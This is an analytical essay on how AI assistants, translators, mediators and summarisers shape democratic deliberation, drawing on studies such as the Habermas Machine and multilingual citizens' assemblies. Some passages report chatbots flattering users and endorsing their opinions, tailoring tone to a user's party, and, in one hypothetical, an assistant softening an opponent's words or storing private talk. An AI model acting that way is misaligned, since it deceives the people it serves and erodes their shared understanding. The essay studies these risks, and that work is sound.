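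Chatbots also tend to agree with whoever is using them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50 per cent more than other people do, and that users trust them more for it. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that this agreement hardens views among like-minded people more than it softens them between opponents, even if it makes the tone friendlier. Chatbots could do both, by correcting a user's facts while flattering the user's values. The Reddit data show neither a sharp convergence nor a sharp split, but they don't resolve the question because they measure how similar comments are, not what positions people hold.

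### Same style, different facts

Even if everybody wrote in the same style, they could still disagree about what had happened. DeepSeek and GPT-4o describe a phone case in nearly the same words, but their answers may differ on subjects where governments have policies. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, journalists found that it declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. Chinese regulations require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

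In a 2024 paper, Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked several models to describe prominent and controversial political figures in English and in Chinese. The same model's assessment of a person often differed between the two languages, and Western and non-Western models gave conflicting assessments of people involved in geopolitical conflicts. Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the legal pressure on Chinese companies remains, and a user in Beijing and one in Taipei could receive equally fluent answers that contradict each other.

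Models could also divide people within one country. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* reports that most larger models lean slightly to the left, which gives conservatives a reason to want their own. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, already offers a chatbot called Arya that gives openly right-wing answers.

The formula from Thejaswi and colleagues can be extended to show when separate models would push people apart. Suppose that Anna's new assistant calls protests "riots" 20 per cent of the time and Ben's does so 80 per cent of the time, and that λ is still 0.8. Anna ends up at 18 per cent and Ben at 70, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 52. In general, the final gap is

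(1 − λ) × (gap between the people) + λ × (gap between their models).

If models lean the same way as their users, people grow further apart only when the models differ more than their users did at the start. The main commercial models probably differ less than their users do in ordinary prose, so they should make people more alike. But national or partisan models may well differ more than their users do on topics such as Taiwan, or a protest that two parties describe differently.

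In Thejaswi and colleagues' framework, personalisation mostly preserves existing differences. They find that if each model keeps learning from its own user, a population can settle into many distinct styles instead of one. A model that exaggerated its user's leanings could widen the differences, and some models respond to a user's politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites a study in which the tone of answers about public figures changed once the model knew the user's party.

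Uneven adoption can create a difference where there was none. If Anna and Ben both start at 10 per cent and only Anna uses the shared model, she moves to 42 and he stays at 10. People may also avoid a machine's style, as some seem to have done with "delve". Yakura and colleagues warn that such words could mark a speaker as less skilled or too reliant on AI. People writing in a second language might suffer most. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI wrote 53 per cent of the Indians' text and 42 per cent of the Americans'. Still, people who avoid "delve" know what it means, so this kind of division threatens mutual respect more than comprehension.

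People are therefore most likely to converge in the style of their everyday writing, when they use the same few assistants with the default settings. Groups are most likely to diverge on political subjects, when a government or party controls what a group's assistant says and the group has little reason to consult another.

### What deliberation loses

Sameness has drawbacks even when it makes people easier to understand. An American who reads that Diwali is a time of happiness and warmth learns almost nothing about it, but the text about Laxmi and earthen lamps would have given them something to ask about. People deliberate partly to learn what others know and care about, and a typical answer leaves much of that out.

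Writers have little reason to prevent this sameness. Thejaswi and colleagues point out that an author who adopts the standard style gains clarity, while everyone else loses the benefit of that author's distinctive voice. Each author considers only their own gain, so people conform more than is good for the group, much as factories pollute too much when the harm falls on others.

Public officials would also find it harder to learn what people think. If 500 residents write to a council about a new road and 400 make the same argument about noise, the council would normally conclude that noise bothers a lot of people. But if most of them asked the same model to draft the letter, the argument may have come from the model, and some residents may have had other worries that the model left out. It could leave out some groups' worries more often than others'. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective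 Opinion* (2026) cites research showing that language models do not sufficiently reflect the opinions of older people, so a concern common among pensioners might be missing even from letters that pensioners send.

Farrell and colleagues suggest building models with different perspectives and having them debate one another, which could bring back neglected arguments. Separate models can also push groups apart, so readers would need to see the whole debate, not just the contribution of the model closest to their own views.

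## Societies and assemblies that deliberate across languages

Several societies have deliberated across languages for decades, mostly with the help of human intermediaries, so people may not have to sound alike, or even share a language, to govern themselves together. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that a shared language was nearly always necessary. Where people read and speak different languages, he thought, each group follows its own newspapers and leaders, and the united public opinion that representative government needs cannot form. The German jurist Dieter Grimm raised a similar objection to European democracy in 1995. If Mill and Grimm were right, groups that could talk only through AI translators would have little hope of deliberating.

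### The European Parliament

MaltaToday's *A new language question for the Maltese* points out that the European Community's first regulation was about languages. The European Union now has 24 official languages, and members of its Parliament may speak in any of them. Each language may have to be interpreted into the 23 others, which makes 24 × 23 = 552 combinations, and few people can interpret from Estonian into Maltese. The Parliament therefore uses a relay system, in which one interpreter puts the speech into English, French or German and others interpret that version into their mother tongues (European Parliament, 2019). A single relay language would require only 46 combinations, 23 into it and 23 out of it. Even so, between 700 and 900 interpreters attend each monthly session in Strasbourg, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Multilingualism in the European Parliament*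 (2019).

In relay interpreting, an Estonian speech reaches a Maltese listener through two interpreters, much as Anna's message reached Ben through two assistants. If the first interpreter makes a mistake, it reaches everyone who depends on that version, but they all hear the same mistake, and members who understand Estonian can point it out during the debate.

The EU gives all 24 language versions of its laws equal force, and judges compare them when they conflict. In 1969, the Court of Justice ruled on a scheme that let people on welfare buy cheap butter. The German and Dutch texts required a coupon with the buyer's name, while the French and Italian texts required only an "individualised" coupon. Erich Stauder, a German who qualified for the butter, objected to giving shopkeepers his name. The Court held that nobody should read one version in isolation, and chose the interpretation that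 did not require a name. Stauder could win because anyone could read all the versions and a court had the authority to reconcile them.

In practice, the languages are not quite equal. European Movement Ireland's *Just the Facts Irish and Multilingualism in the EU* reports that Irish and Maltese will lack full interpretation in Parliament until 2029, partly because too few people are qualified. Many officials also speak English to one another. Szabo (2026) concludes that English works as a shared second language only within the wider infrastructure of multilingualism. For example, someone who gets stuck in English can switch to her own language as long as an interpreter is available. Szabo also asks how AI translation will affect this infrastructure.

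### Ordinary citizens with headphones

In the Europolis project, 348 randomly selected citizens from all 27 countries then in the EU discussed immigration and climate change a week before the 2009 European elections. They met in 25 groups, each with two or three languages, a moderator and interpreters. *Confronting European Diversity* (Fiket, Olsen and Trenz, 2014) reports that only 12 per cent of participants afterwards saw language as a barrier to following the debate. About 88 per cent said that people had participated equally, and 84 per cent felt that the others respected what they had to say.

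Fiket and colleagues, however, analysed recordings of four groups' debates on immigration and found that speakers of the moderator's language dominated two of them. In one group, which had an Italian moderator, Italians made 65 per cent of the contributions to the first discussion, Swedes 23 per cent and Spaniards 12 per cent, after adjusting for the number of people who spoke each language. The Spaniards did not speak at all in the last discussion. The 88 per cent figure covers all 25 groups, so both results can be right, but people may also overlook an imbalance that does not affect them.

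The reasons people gave changed too. In the first discussions, 26 per cent of the reasons concerned the interests of the speaker's own country or group and 32 per cent concerned Europe. By the last discussions, these figures were 12.5 and 46 per cent. However, the later figures rest on only 25 contributions, so a few remarks could account for the change. Fiket and colleagues also had no comparable monolingual groups, so it is hard to say whether interpretation improved the discussions or merely did them no great harm. They suggest that interpretation may have helped because people had to speak slowly, headphones focused their attention, and participants were less able to assume they knew whom they could ignore, as people do among compatriots.

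The EU used interpreters on a larger scale in the Conference on the Future of Europe from 2021 to 2022. Four panels of about 200 randomly selected citizens deliberated in 24 languages and sent recommendations to a plenary of politicians and citizens. In Missions Publiques' *Multilingualism, a condition for keeping democracy alive*, an organiser answers sceptics who thought deliberation becomes impractical beyond two or three languages, but admits that interpretation slowed the exchanges and left a little less time for discussion.

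The EU has kept holding such panels. *Randomly selected people find common cause in 24 languages* (Pope, 2026) describes one from late 2025, in which 150 citizens spent three weekends discussing fairness between generations. Each group had about a dozen people and three or four languages. Most assemblies reshuffle their groups so that people hear more views, but here the groups stayed the same to keep interpretation manageable. Organisers arranged the seats so that citizens could see their interpreters, and invited them to visit the booths. One interpreter liked the slower pace because people could not interrupt and had to listen to each speaker to the end.

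A Portuguese member sometimes felt that her points were getting lost in translation, and a German member was embarrassed by how easily German concerns got a hearing. Pope wrote for DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, and relied on observation and interviews. Still, the panel and Europolis together are good evidence that ordinary people can deliberate without a common language. They don't show that a whole continent could, since only a few hundred people attended and the organisers gave them all the same briefings.

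### When interpreters intervene

Interpreters can also affect who is heard. The sociologist Nicole Doerr spent about ten years observing activist groups for her book *Political Translation*. Levine (2018), in *Review of Political Translation*, describes Doerr's surprise that a multilingual meeting was fairer than meetings where nobody needed translation. Experienced organisers tended to listen to one another and to treat requests to speak more slowly as a nuisance. The interpreters stayed out of the debate itself, but they saw it as their job to make sure the people they served could be heard, so they often objected to how others ran the meeting.

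At a gathering in Paris, they went on strike and demanded that the organisers add more immigrants to the list of official speakers. The meeting could not continue without them, and the organisers quickly agreed.

Doerr calls interpreters who act like this a "third voice", distinct from both the participants and the facilitator. The role is open to abuse. In a Californian city, bilingual elected officials translated for residents while pursuing their own interests, and repeatedly interrupted those who spoke Spanish. Community organisers then held their own forums and invited the officials. Volunteers there translated, explained technical terms and insisted that the officials answer specific questions. The city council later made some concessions.

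Doerr studied mostly left-wing groups that were already committed to equality, which may have made them more willing to give in to their interpreters. *Can democracy work in multiethnic multilingual social movements* (Doerr, 2018) lists case studies from five Western countries, but case studies can't show how often multilingual groups do better. Levine also stresses that the successful translators had organised power behind them. More accurate translation alone would not have put more immigrants on the list in Paris.

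It would be easy to program an AI interpreter to interrupt when one language group has said nothing for twenty minutes, but few people would want it to shut down a meeting over the choice of speakers. Participants could argue with the strikers in Paris and find out what they wanted, but it would be much harder to question a company about a decision its software had made.

### Switzerland and Belgium

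Switzerland is the usual counterexample to Mill. Roughly six in ten residents mainly speak German, more than a fifth French, about 8 per cent Italian and a small minority Romansh. Federal laws have equal force in German, French and Italian. The larger chamber of parliament has interpreters, but in the smaller one members speak their own languages and rely on colleagues to understand. Before a national referendum, every voter receives a booklet, in an official language, that sets out the arguments of the government and its opponents.

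German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss mostly follow different newspapers and broadcasters, and sometimes vote very differently. In 1992, 50.3 per cent of voters rejected membership of the European Economic Area, although the French-speaking cantons voted heavily in favour. The result was a bitter disappointment there, but French speakers could still see that the whole country had answered the same question.

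Belgium's Dutch and French speakers also have separate media, and they have fewer occasions to argue with each other. The main parties split along language lines between 1968 and 1978. Most voters in Flanders now can't vote for a French-speaking party, and most voters in Wallonia can't vote for a Flemish one, so politicians have little reason to explain themselves to the other language group. Belgium doesn't hold national referendums, which might oblige them to do so.

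In December 2006, the French-language broadcaster RTBF interrupted its evening programme to announce that Flanders had declared independence. The report was a hoax meant to start a debate, and many viewers believed it. Those who understood Dutch could have checked by switching to a Flemish channel, if they thought of it. After the 2010 election, Belgium's parties took 541 days to form a government. Disputes over money and regional powers explain much of the delay, and language divisions made them harder to settle. Pope reports that most tables in Belgium's national citizens' assemblies use only one language, even though the facilitators move easily between French and Dutch.

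Both countries have separate media, so separate media alone can't explain why Switzerland manages better. Nationwide parties and referendums are more likely reasons, although comparing two countries with such different histories can't settle the matter. If parties and referendums are the reason, people whose AI assistants gave them different news could still deliberate together as long as some institution regularly put the same question and the same text in front of them all.

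Switzerland also depends on people learning a second national language, a practice that may be weakening. In September 2025, Zurich's cantonal parliament voted to move the start of French lessons from primary to secondary school.

### Seventeen languages among 9,400 people

In the far north of Vanuatu, a country in the South Pacific, neighbours traditionally learned one another's languages instead of relying on interpreters. François (2012), in *The dynamics of linguistic diversity*, counts 17 languages among the 9,400 people of the Torres and Banks Islands. All descend from one language that settlers brought about 3,000 years ago, but speakers of one can no longer understand another without learning it.

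The islanders traded and formed alliances, and 20 to 30 per cent of marriages were between people from different language communities, so isolation doesn't explain their many languages. François argues that they valued local differences and treated new words and pronunciations as signs of where a person came from. Contact made the languages alike in other ways. He translated the sentence "They don't know our language very well yet" into all 17, and nearly the same word-by-word gloss fits every version, although most of the words look completely different.

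These islanders had frequent contact without ending up with one vocabulary because, unlike the agents in the naming game, they could keep several words for the same thing. In Jōlap, a village of 500 people, François heard four languages in public every day, and enough people knew several of them for everybody to be understood. No language had more prestige than the others. He studied everyday speech, not political debate, so his work can't show how well the villagers deliberated. Relying on people to know several languages also suits small places where many have in-laws in the next village, since citizens of a large country have much less reason to learn how distant strangers talk.

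This habit is weakening because people have an easier option in Bislama, an English-based pidgin that spread through Vanuatu in the twentieth century. Islanders increasingly use it with anyone from elsewhere, and François warns that smaller languages may come to be known only within their own communities. He met at least four couples with different first languages who spoke to their children in Bislama because they thought a multilingual home would be too difficult, although such homes had long been normal. Between 1999 and 2009, the share of households that mainly used Bislama rose from 23 to 34 per cent nationally and from 8 to 14 per cent in the northern islands.

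This is some of the best evidence for the fourth link in the fragmentation argument, in which people come to depend on an intermediary. But two islanders who use Bislama both know the language, so they can still check what the other means. People who rely on AI translation may end up with no language in common.

### Assemblies that have used AI

The 2025 EU panel used machine translation for its written drafts. Twelve groups had to refine the same recommendations at once. Each group typically edited the English text. Software immediately translated the changes into four other major languages, and interpreters translated them aloud into the rest. Pope reports that translation quality fell for less widely spoken languages. An Estonian interpreter still laughed about a recent machine translation that had turned "foot and mouth disease" into "football and infantry". Interpreters have an interest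 in pointing out such errors, and newer systems make fewer, but this panel had people present to catch them.

*Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (MacDonald-Nelson and Terry, 2026) describes how 40 randomly selected residents of the Luxembourg city, which has a population of 38,000, used a platform called Dembrane in 2026. A phone on each table recorded and transcribed the conversation, and the software produced an analysis of it. Members and facilitators checked the analysis together and corrected any misrepresentations before the software translated it for the other tables. This allowed one facilitator who spoke no French to follow the French-speaking groups. Human interpreters handled the plenary presentations.

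The organisers had planned to mix languages at each table, with facilitators and bilingual members translating. After the first session they grouped people by language instead, because constant interpretation slowed the conversation and some people hesitated to speak. Those who spoke several languages could still move between tables. The software made it easier to share results between the groups, but members heard fewer people from other language groups directly. In the network models' terms, the between-community contact rate fell, and more of the remaining contact passed through a machine.

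Facilitators found the technology helpful. But MacDonald-Nelson and Terry had advised the city on the project, wrote before it ended, and gave no error rates. An earlier assembly in Luxembourg offers a comparison, since its members deliberated in the country's three official languages without interpretation. Verhasselt (2026) studied their experiences in *Exploring the (e)quality of a multilingual citizens’ assembly*.

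In December 2025, Rochester, Minnesota, tried out glasses that provide live AI translation at a public forum. The National Civic League's *Translation Technology Pilot* notes that more pairs of glasses could allow translation in both directions. It recommends using such tools for limited periods, slowing down the discussion and letting people opt out. No published evaluation seems to compare an assembly that used AI interpretation with a similar one that used human interpreters, or to test whether members understood each other equally well.

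### Public interpreters and private assistants

In the successful cases, some people know more than one of the languages, institutions make everyone deal with the same questions, and people can refer to a common record. Where there are interpreters, participants can identify them and complain about them, and everyone who listens in the same language hears the same words.

Listeners are more likely to catch an interpreting mistake when they all hear the same version than when each uses a private AI assistant. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people listen to the same French interpretation of a speech in Estonian, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a particular mistake. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If 200 private assistants each produce a different version with different mistakes, only one person hears each mistake,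 and the chance that it is noticed is 1 per cent. Assistants that run on the same model may well repeat one another's mistakes, but a listener who noticed one would still have to learn that others had heard it too.

Interpreters and private assistants also differ in whom they serve. The European Union's interpreters work for the meeting as a whole and must remain neutral and keep what they hear confidential. A private assistant works for its user and for the company that runs it. It might soften an opponent's words to please its user, or store a conversation that the other person thought was private. Many people would gladly accept a translator that was on their side, but if all the participants used one, they couldn't be sure what the others had heard.

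Some of these weaknesses come from how companies design assistants. An assembly could run a single AI interpreter for everyone, publish one version in each language and have bilingual people check samples. It could also keep a better record than human interpreters do. The European Parliament warns that its interpretation is not an authentic record of what members said, whereas software can store every original sentence next to its translation. But checking would still depend on bilingual people, and software can't supply institutions like Switzerland's referendums.

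AI's clearest advantage is that it costs less than interpreters, though this matters more for small meetings than for large ones. Each EU panel costs about €1.5 million, or €10,000 for each of 150 citizens. An official told Pope that interpretation costs no more than travel and accommodation, so replacing every interpreter would save at most half of the total. But a small assembly in Jersey, held in one language, cost about €50,000 in total. An organiser with that budget could hardly afford teams of interpreters, and many town meetings would have no translation without AI.

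AI could also reach people whom official interpretation leaves out. Many EU residents speak Arabic or Turkish, which are not among the EU's 24 official languages. In Brussels, people who speak only Arabic or only Turkish often have to bring a relative or friend to interpret if they are selected for an assembly. In Esch, a Turkish-speaking member took part through her husband. Members may not want to say everything in front of a relative, and even careful relatives have opinions of their own. The residents of the Californian city could have used a translation app to check what their bilingual officials were telling them. At present, AI translation tends to be worst in rarely spoken languages, so some of the people who need it most would get the poorest translations and have the fewest bilingual neighbours to correct them.

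## AI mediators that try to bring groups together

Organisers can set up an AI mediator to serve a whole group by summarising its members' views or drafting statements they might all accept. The aim is to build common ground, which other AI intermediaries may erode. But people can approve the same text without understanding one another, and any benefit may disappear once they have to talk without the mediator.

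The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Its language model, Chinchilla, is now several generations old, but much of the later debate is still about this design.

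### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes and went through six steps:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
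3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule and shows the group the drafts that do best.
5. People rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The models then produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

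The voting rule matters because a language model often drafts several versions of the same idea. Suppose three of five members want to lower the voting age, and the model drafts three nearly identical statements in favour and one against. If only first choices counted, each supporter might pick a different version, and the statement against would win with two votes. The Schulze method, one of the rules that avoid this, compares statements two at a time, so each version in favour beats the one against by three votes to two.

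### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups to write group statements and offered a generous bonus for each one the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the person's 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers accounted for their greater length. The human mediators were amateurs and had no critique round in which to improve their drafts, so the result doesn't show that the machine beats a professional. Speed is a clearer advantage, since the machine took seconds and people needed several minutes.

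Using the machine also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five discussions. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

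In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement did not change, so reading other people's views can't explain the effect. The effect may not require AI, because views converged similarly when the group had preferred the human mediator's statement.

The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority view. The researchers used software to place each text on a scale from agreement to disagreement, and found that minority opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. The critiques probably account for the increase, since people in the minority had more to object to in the first statements. Even so, the majority side gained supporters somewhat more often than the minority side.

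Most participants came from an online recruitment site, but 200 were a representative sample who took part in a virtual citizens' assembly. They met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and considered nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But every group in the assembly used the machine, so some members may have changed their minds just from thinking about the question. The assembly also had no expert witnesses, who are standard at such events.

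### Agreeing on a text

None of these measurements shows whether people understood one another. Participants who used the machine learned about the others' views only from text that a model had written. Those who read one another's opinions saw the others' own words and may have understood better why they disagreed, even though nobody changed their position.

A group can also agree on a statement because it is vague. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, gives the example "the wage should be fair". An employer and a trade unionist could both endorse this sentence while having quite different wages in mind. A system that looks for the statement with the most support may favour vague statements, because each reader can interpret them differently. It would then hide the kind of difference in meaning that people most need to notice.

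The Habermas Machine mostly avoided vagueness in small groups. Outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators. But Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that optimising for endorsement in large groups could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Most of them work at Google DeepMind, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

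AI mediators that use only statements people wrote themselves can still end up with vague agreement. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, prefer systems that discover consensus among human statements to systems that generate it, because a generated statement may replace people's own deliberation. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) reports on a project that looked for statements with support from both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Even these peacebuilders agreed more easily on "anodyne or abstract statements" than on specific ones, which made it harder to find anything concrete enough for a peace agreement.

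Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply that common ground can include a clear account of what the group disagrees about, and the group can then vote on or negotiate those points. This is a good answer, but a mediator rewarded for agreement will not necessarily write such accounts. Its designers would have to ask people both whether they endorse the statement and whether it describes the disagreement correctly.

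### Rewording what two people say

A mediator can also help people who talk to each other directly. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) put 1,574 Americans in online chats with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, an assistant running on GPT-3, an early language model, offered one person three rewrites of their message before they sent it, at every other turn. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The person could send or edit any of these or keep the original, and accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

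Partners who received at least one such message rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher. They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents and let them make their case, or about 6 points when the chat ran to its full length. People who had the assistant also became more willing to do this, but they did not rate the conversation higher. The assistant had no effect on opinions of gun laws, which is what the researchers intended.

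The rating of the conversation depended partly on whether people felt "heard and understood" by their partner. With this assistant, that feeling is weak evidence of being understood. In Clark and Brennan's account of conversation, restating someone's point is one of the best ways to show that you have understood it, but here GPT-3 wrote the restatement and the user could send it with a click. Some users probably understood their partners better after reading a good restatement, but their partners could not tell which users had.

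In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used a language model to vary political messages and asked people in the United States and Britain to reply. Messages that gave reasons, had a better tone and showed willingness to compromise made a high-quality reply 1.6 to 2 times as likely. They also made people more open to other views, but again did not change their political attitudes. These results and the chat-room experiment in which suggestions took account of everyone's views are fairly consistent evidence that AI can make political arguments more civil while people are using it.

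### AI facilitators in live discussions

Other systems leave the wording to the participants and manage the discussion, for example by summarising it or inviting quiet members to speak. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Stanford's online deliberation platform, in which participants rated automated moderation as highly as human moderation on several questions, such as whether the group had considered opposing arguments.

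Similar ratings could also mean that the facilitator makes little difference. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money between charities. On a five-point scale, people without a facilitator gave an average of 4.5 for both satisfaction and feeling heard. With an AI facilitator, the averages were 4.5 and 4.4. Three people who get on well may not need a facilitator, and scores this high leave little room for improvement, so a larger or angrier group would be a harder test.

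A facilitator can help some members more than others. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) compared two AI facilitators in about 900 live sessions. One followed instructions that experts had written for the task, and several participants complained that it paid attention to only one or two people. The other, which had learned from earlier discussions when to speak, used 29 per cent fewer words, and slightly more of its participants had no complaints. Groups found their discussions similarly productive with either facilitator.

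All these participants had agreed to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A citizens' assembly that uses an AI facilitator may therefore fail to attract some of the people whose doubts about AI it most needs to hear.

### Summarising thousands of comments

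Governments often receive more public comments than officials can read. Language models can sort and summarise them in hours. Beth Noveck, a scholar of public participation, argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that such summaries are not neutral, because whatever they leave out may never reach decision-makers.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models represent individual opinions when summarising them. Researchers collected 1,000 opinions each from Americans on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, and asked contributors whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. The models then summarised all the opinions on each question. A scoring model, trained on thousands of human judgements, rated how well the summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

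People who thought they were in the minority got lower scores with every model. The gap was only about 0.02 on AI but reached 0.08 on tariffs, slightly more than the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores in the main test. Opinions that software identified as unusual also scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. That gap nearly vanished when the researchers picked opinions at random instead, so the smaller size of the minority groups does not explain it.

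These figures are approximate because the scoring model's ratings correlate only moderately with those of human judges (about 0.48). Some people who described themselves as being in the minority had also written that they weren't sure what they thought, and unclear opinions are hard to represent well in a summary. Still, the pattern appeared with both definitions of a minority. The Habermas Machine gave minorities more than their share of weight, but only after they had read and criticised a draft, which people who send comments to a government usually can't do.

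The summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but not beyond that. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest working in stages. With 1,000 residents, the machine would first look for common ground within each of 100 tables of ten people, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could read the statements from every stage and see where a point had been dropped.

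This would make mistakes easier to find, but small groups can also erase a widespread concern. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 residents worry about the same dangerous crossing, and one of them sits at each table. If a table's statement includes only points that at least two people there raised, the crossing would be dropped at the first stage and appear in none of the published statements, although a tenth of the residents mentioned it. No later stage could recover it.

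To find the crossing, someone would need a link from the summary back to the original comments. Noveck asks for this traceability, along with accuracy, room for disagreement, a right for people to contest how a summary represents them, and a clear connection to a decision. One way to provide traceability would be to attach quotations to each sentence of the summary and send contributors a link to any sentence that used their comment. Each resident could then check their own comment, since an official can't check all 1,000. Residents who got no link would learn that the summary had left them out, and officials would probably notice 100 complaints about the same crossing.

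Quotations can't show whether a summary gives each view the right weight, since a writer can find a genuine quotation for almost anything. Dissenting notes would help. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose letting participants add context or challenge factual claims, as X users do with Community Notes, and using AI to help combine the objections. They also suggest showing people how the machine predicted they would rank each draft, so that they could correct the predictions. Both ideas would give minorities something like the critique round that seems to have helped them in the experiments.

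These remedies have drawbacks. Publishing quotations may make people write less frankly and could expose them, particularly in a small town. Checking takes time, so those with the most free time may have the most influence over the final summary. A right to contest a summary does little if no official has to respond to the challenge. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

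### After the machine is gone

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues measured people's positions only immediately before and after the discussions, so their results can't show whether the agreement lasted. Argyle and colleagues contacted their participants again nearly three months later and found no evidence that the benefits had persisted. This discouraging result is the most direct evidence so far on whether the benefits of an AI mediator last after people stop using it.

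However, the chats averaged only twelve messages, and short conversations between people usually have no lasting effect either. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) notes that in earlier research, the effects of single conversations between Democrats and Republicans faded within three months. In its own experiments, people talked with a chatbot for five minutes about how the other party's supporters think. A week later, they were still slightly warmer towards those supporters, by 0.12 standard deviations. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that AI conversations reduced polarisation immediately but had no lasting effect on the study's main measures.

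Changes of opinion fade too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI system trying to persuade people shifted their attitudes by 12.9 percentage points at first, but the effect was only 1.9 points five to ten months later. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to almost nothing. Mediation is a different task, but an eight-point rise in agreement could easily shrink too.

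Longer contact may work better. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which hostility between parties stayed lower after deliberative forums, where people discuss issues at length without an AI mediator. If the length of the discussion is the reason, an AI mediator that a group used for months might have lasting effects that a single chat doesn't.

AI might also leave people with skills they can use without it. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which those who reflected with an AI system became more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was just as large after 14 days.

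Help from AI may also leave people worse at a task when they later do it alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a four-week study in which people judged whether news items were true, sometimes with an AI system's help. They were more accurate with the help, but their accuracy on new items without it fell by about 8 percentage points at each step of the study. Accuracy also fell, by 3.5 points a step, on the items they judged before getting any help in a session, so tiredness or boredom may explain part of the decline. The AI in this study helped people reach answers, whereas the system that asked people to reflect made them do more of the thinking. If that difference explains the results, people are more likely to learn to understand one another from a mediator that makes them write their own restatements than from one that writes restatements for them.

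Researchers have apparently not yet tested whether AI mediators teach group members to understand their opponents or make them dependent on the mediator. They could assign some groups an AI mediator and others a human one for several months, and have the rest talk directly. Then they would take the mediators away and have each group discuss a new issue. Members would explain their opponents' reasons, and the opponents would judge whether the explanations were right. If the groups that had used AI did better than those that had talked directly, the mediator would have taught them something. If they did worse, it would have made them dependent, even if they had agreed more often while using it. For now, the evidence supports using AI mediators to get through a particular discussion, but not relying on them to build lasting common ground.

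## What collective oversight of AI needs from public deliberation

Collective oversight of AI is the public's ability to notice, judge and correct what AI systems and their makers do, through debate, the press, law and institutions. People can do this without knowing how AI works, much as patients who can't read an X-ray can still demand safe hospitals. But they have to find out when something has gone wrong, and agree enough on what happened to argue about the remedy. AI intermediaries could weaken this oversight by giving groups different accounts of the same event. The companies that make the most popular intermediaries are also among those the public needs to oversee.

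Oversight takes roughly six steps, which need different amounts of common ground:

1. Noticing a harm. One engineer, victim or journalist is enough, if that person can reach others.
2. Describing it in terms others accept. This needs common ground across the whole public, because people who picture different events will argue past each other.
3. Comparing it with other cases. Specialists can do this if they have comparable records.
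4. Judging what to do. Experts can estimate what a rule would cost and prevent, but everyone has a say in how much risk to accept.
5. Authorising action. Parliaments, regulators and courts do this, and voters need to know roughly what they did and why.
6. Checking the result. Auditors and courts can do most of this, if outsiders can check them too.

Most people can leave comparing and checking to specialists, as long as these meet Gutmann and Thompson's conditions for relying on experts.

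### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

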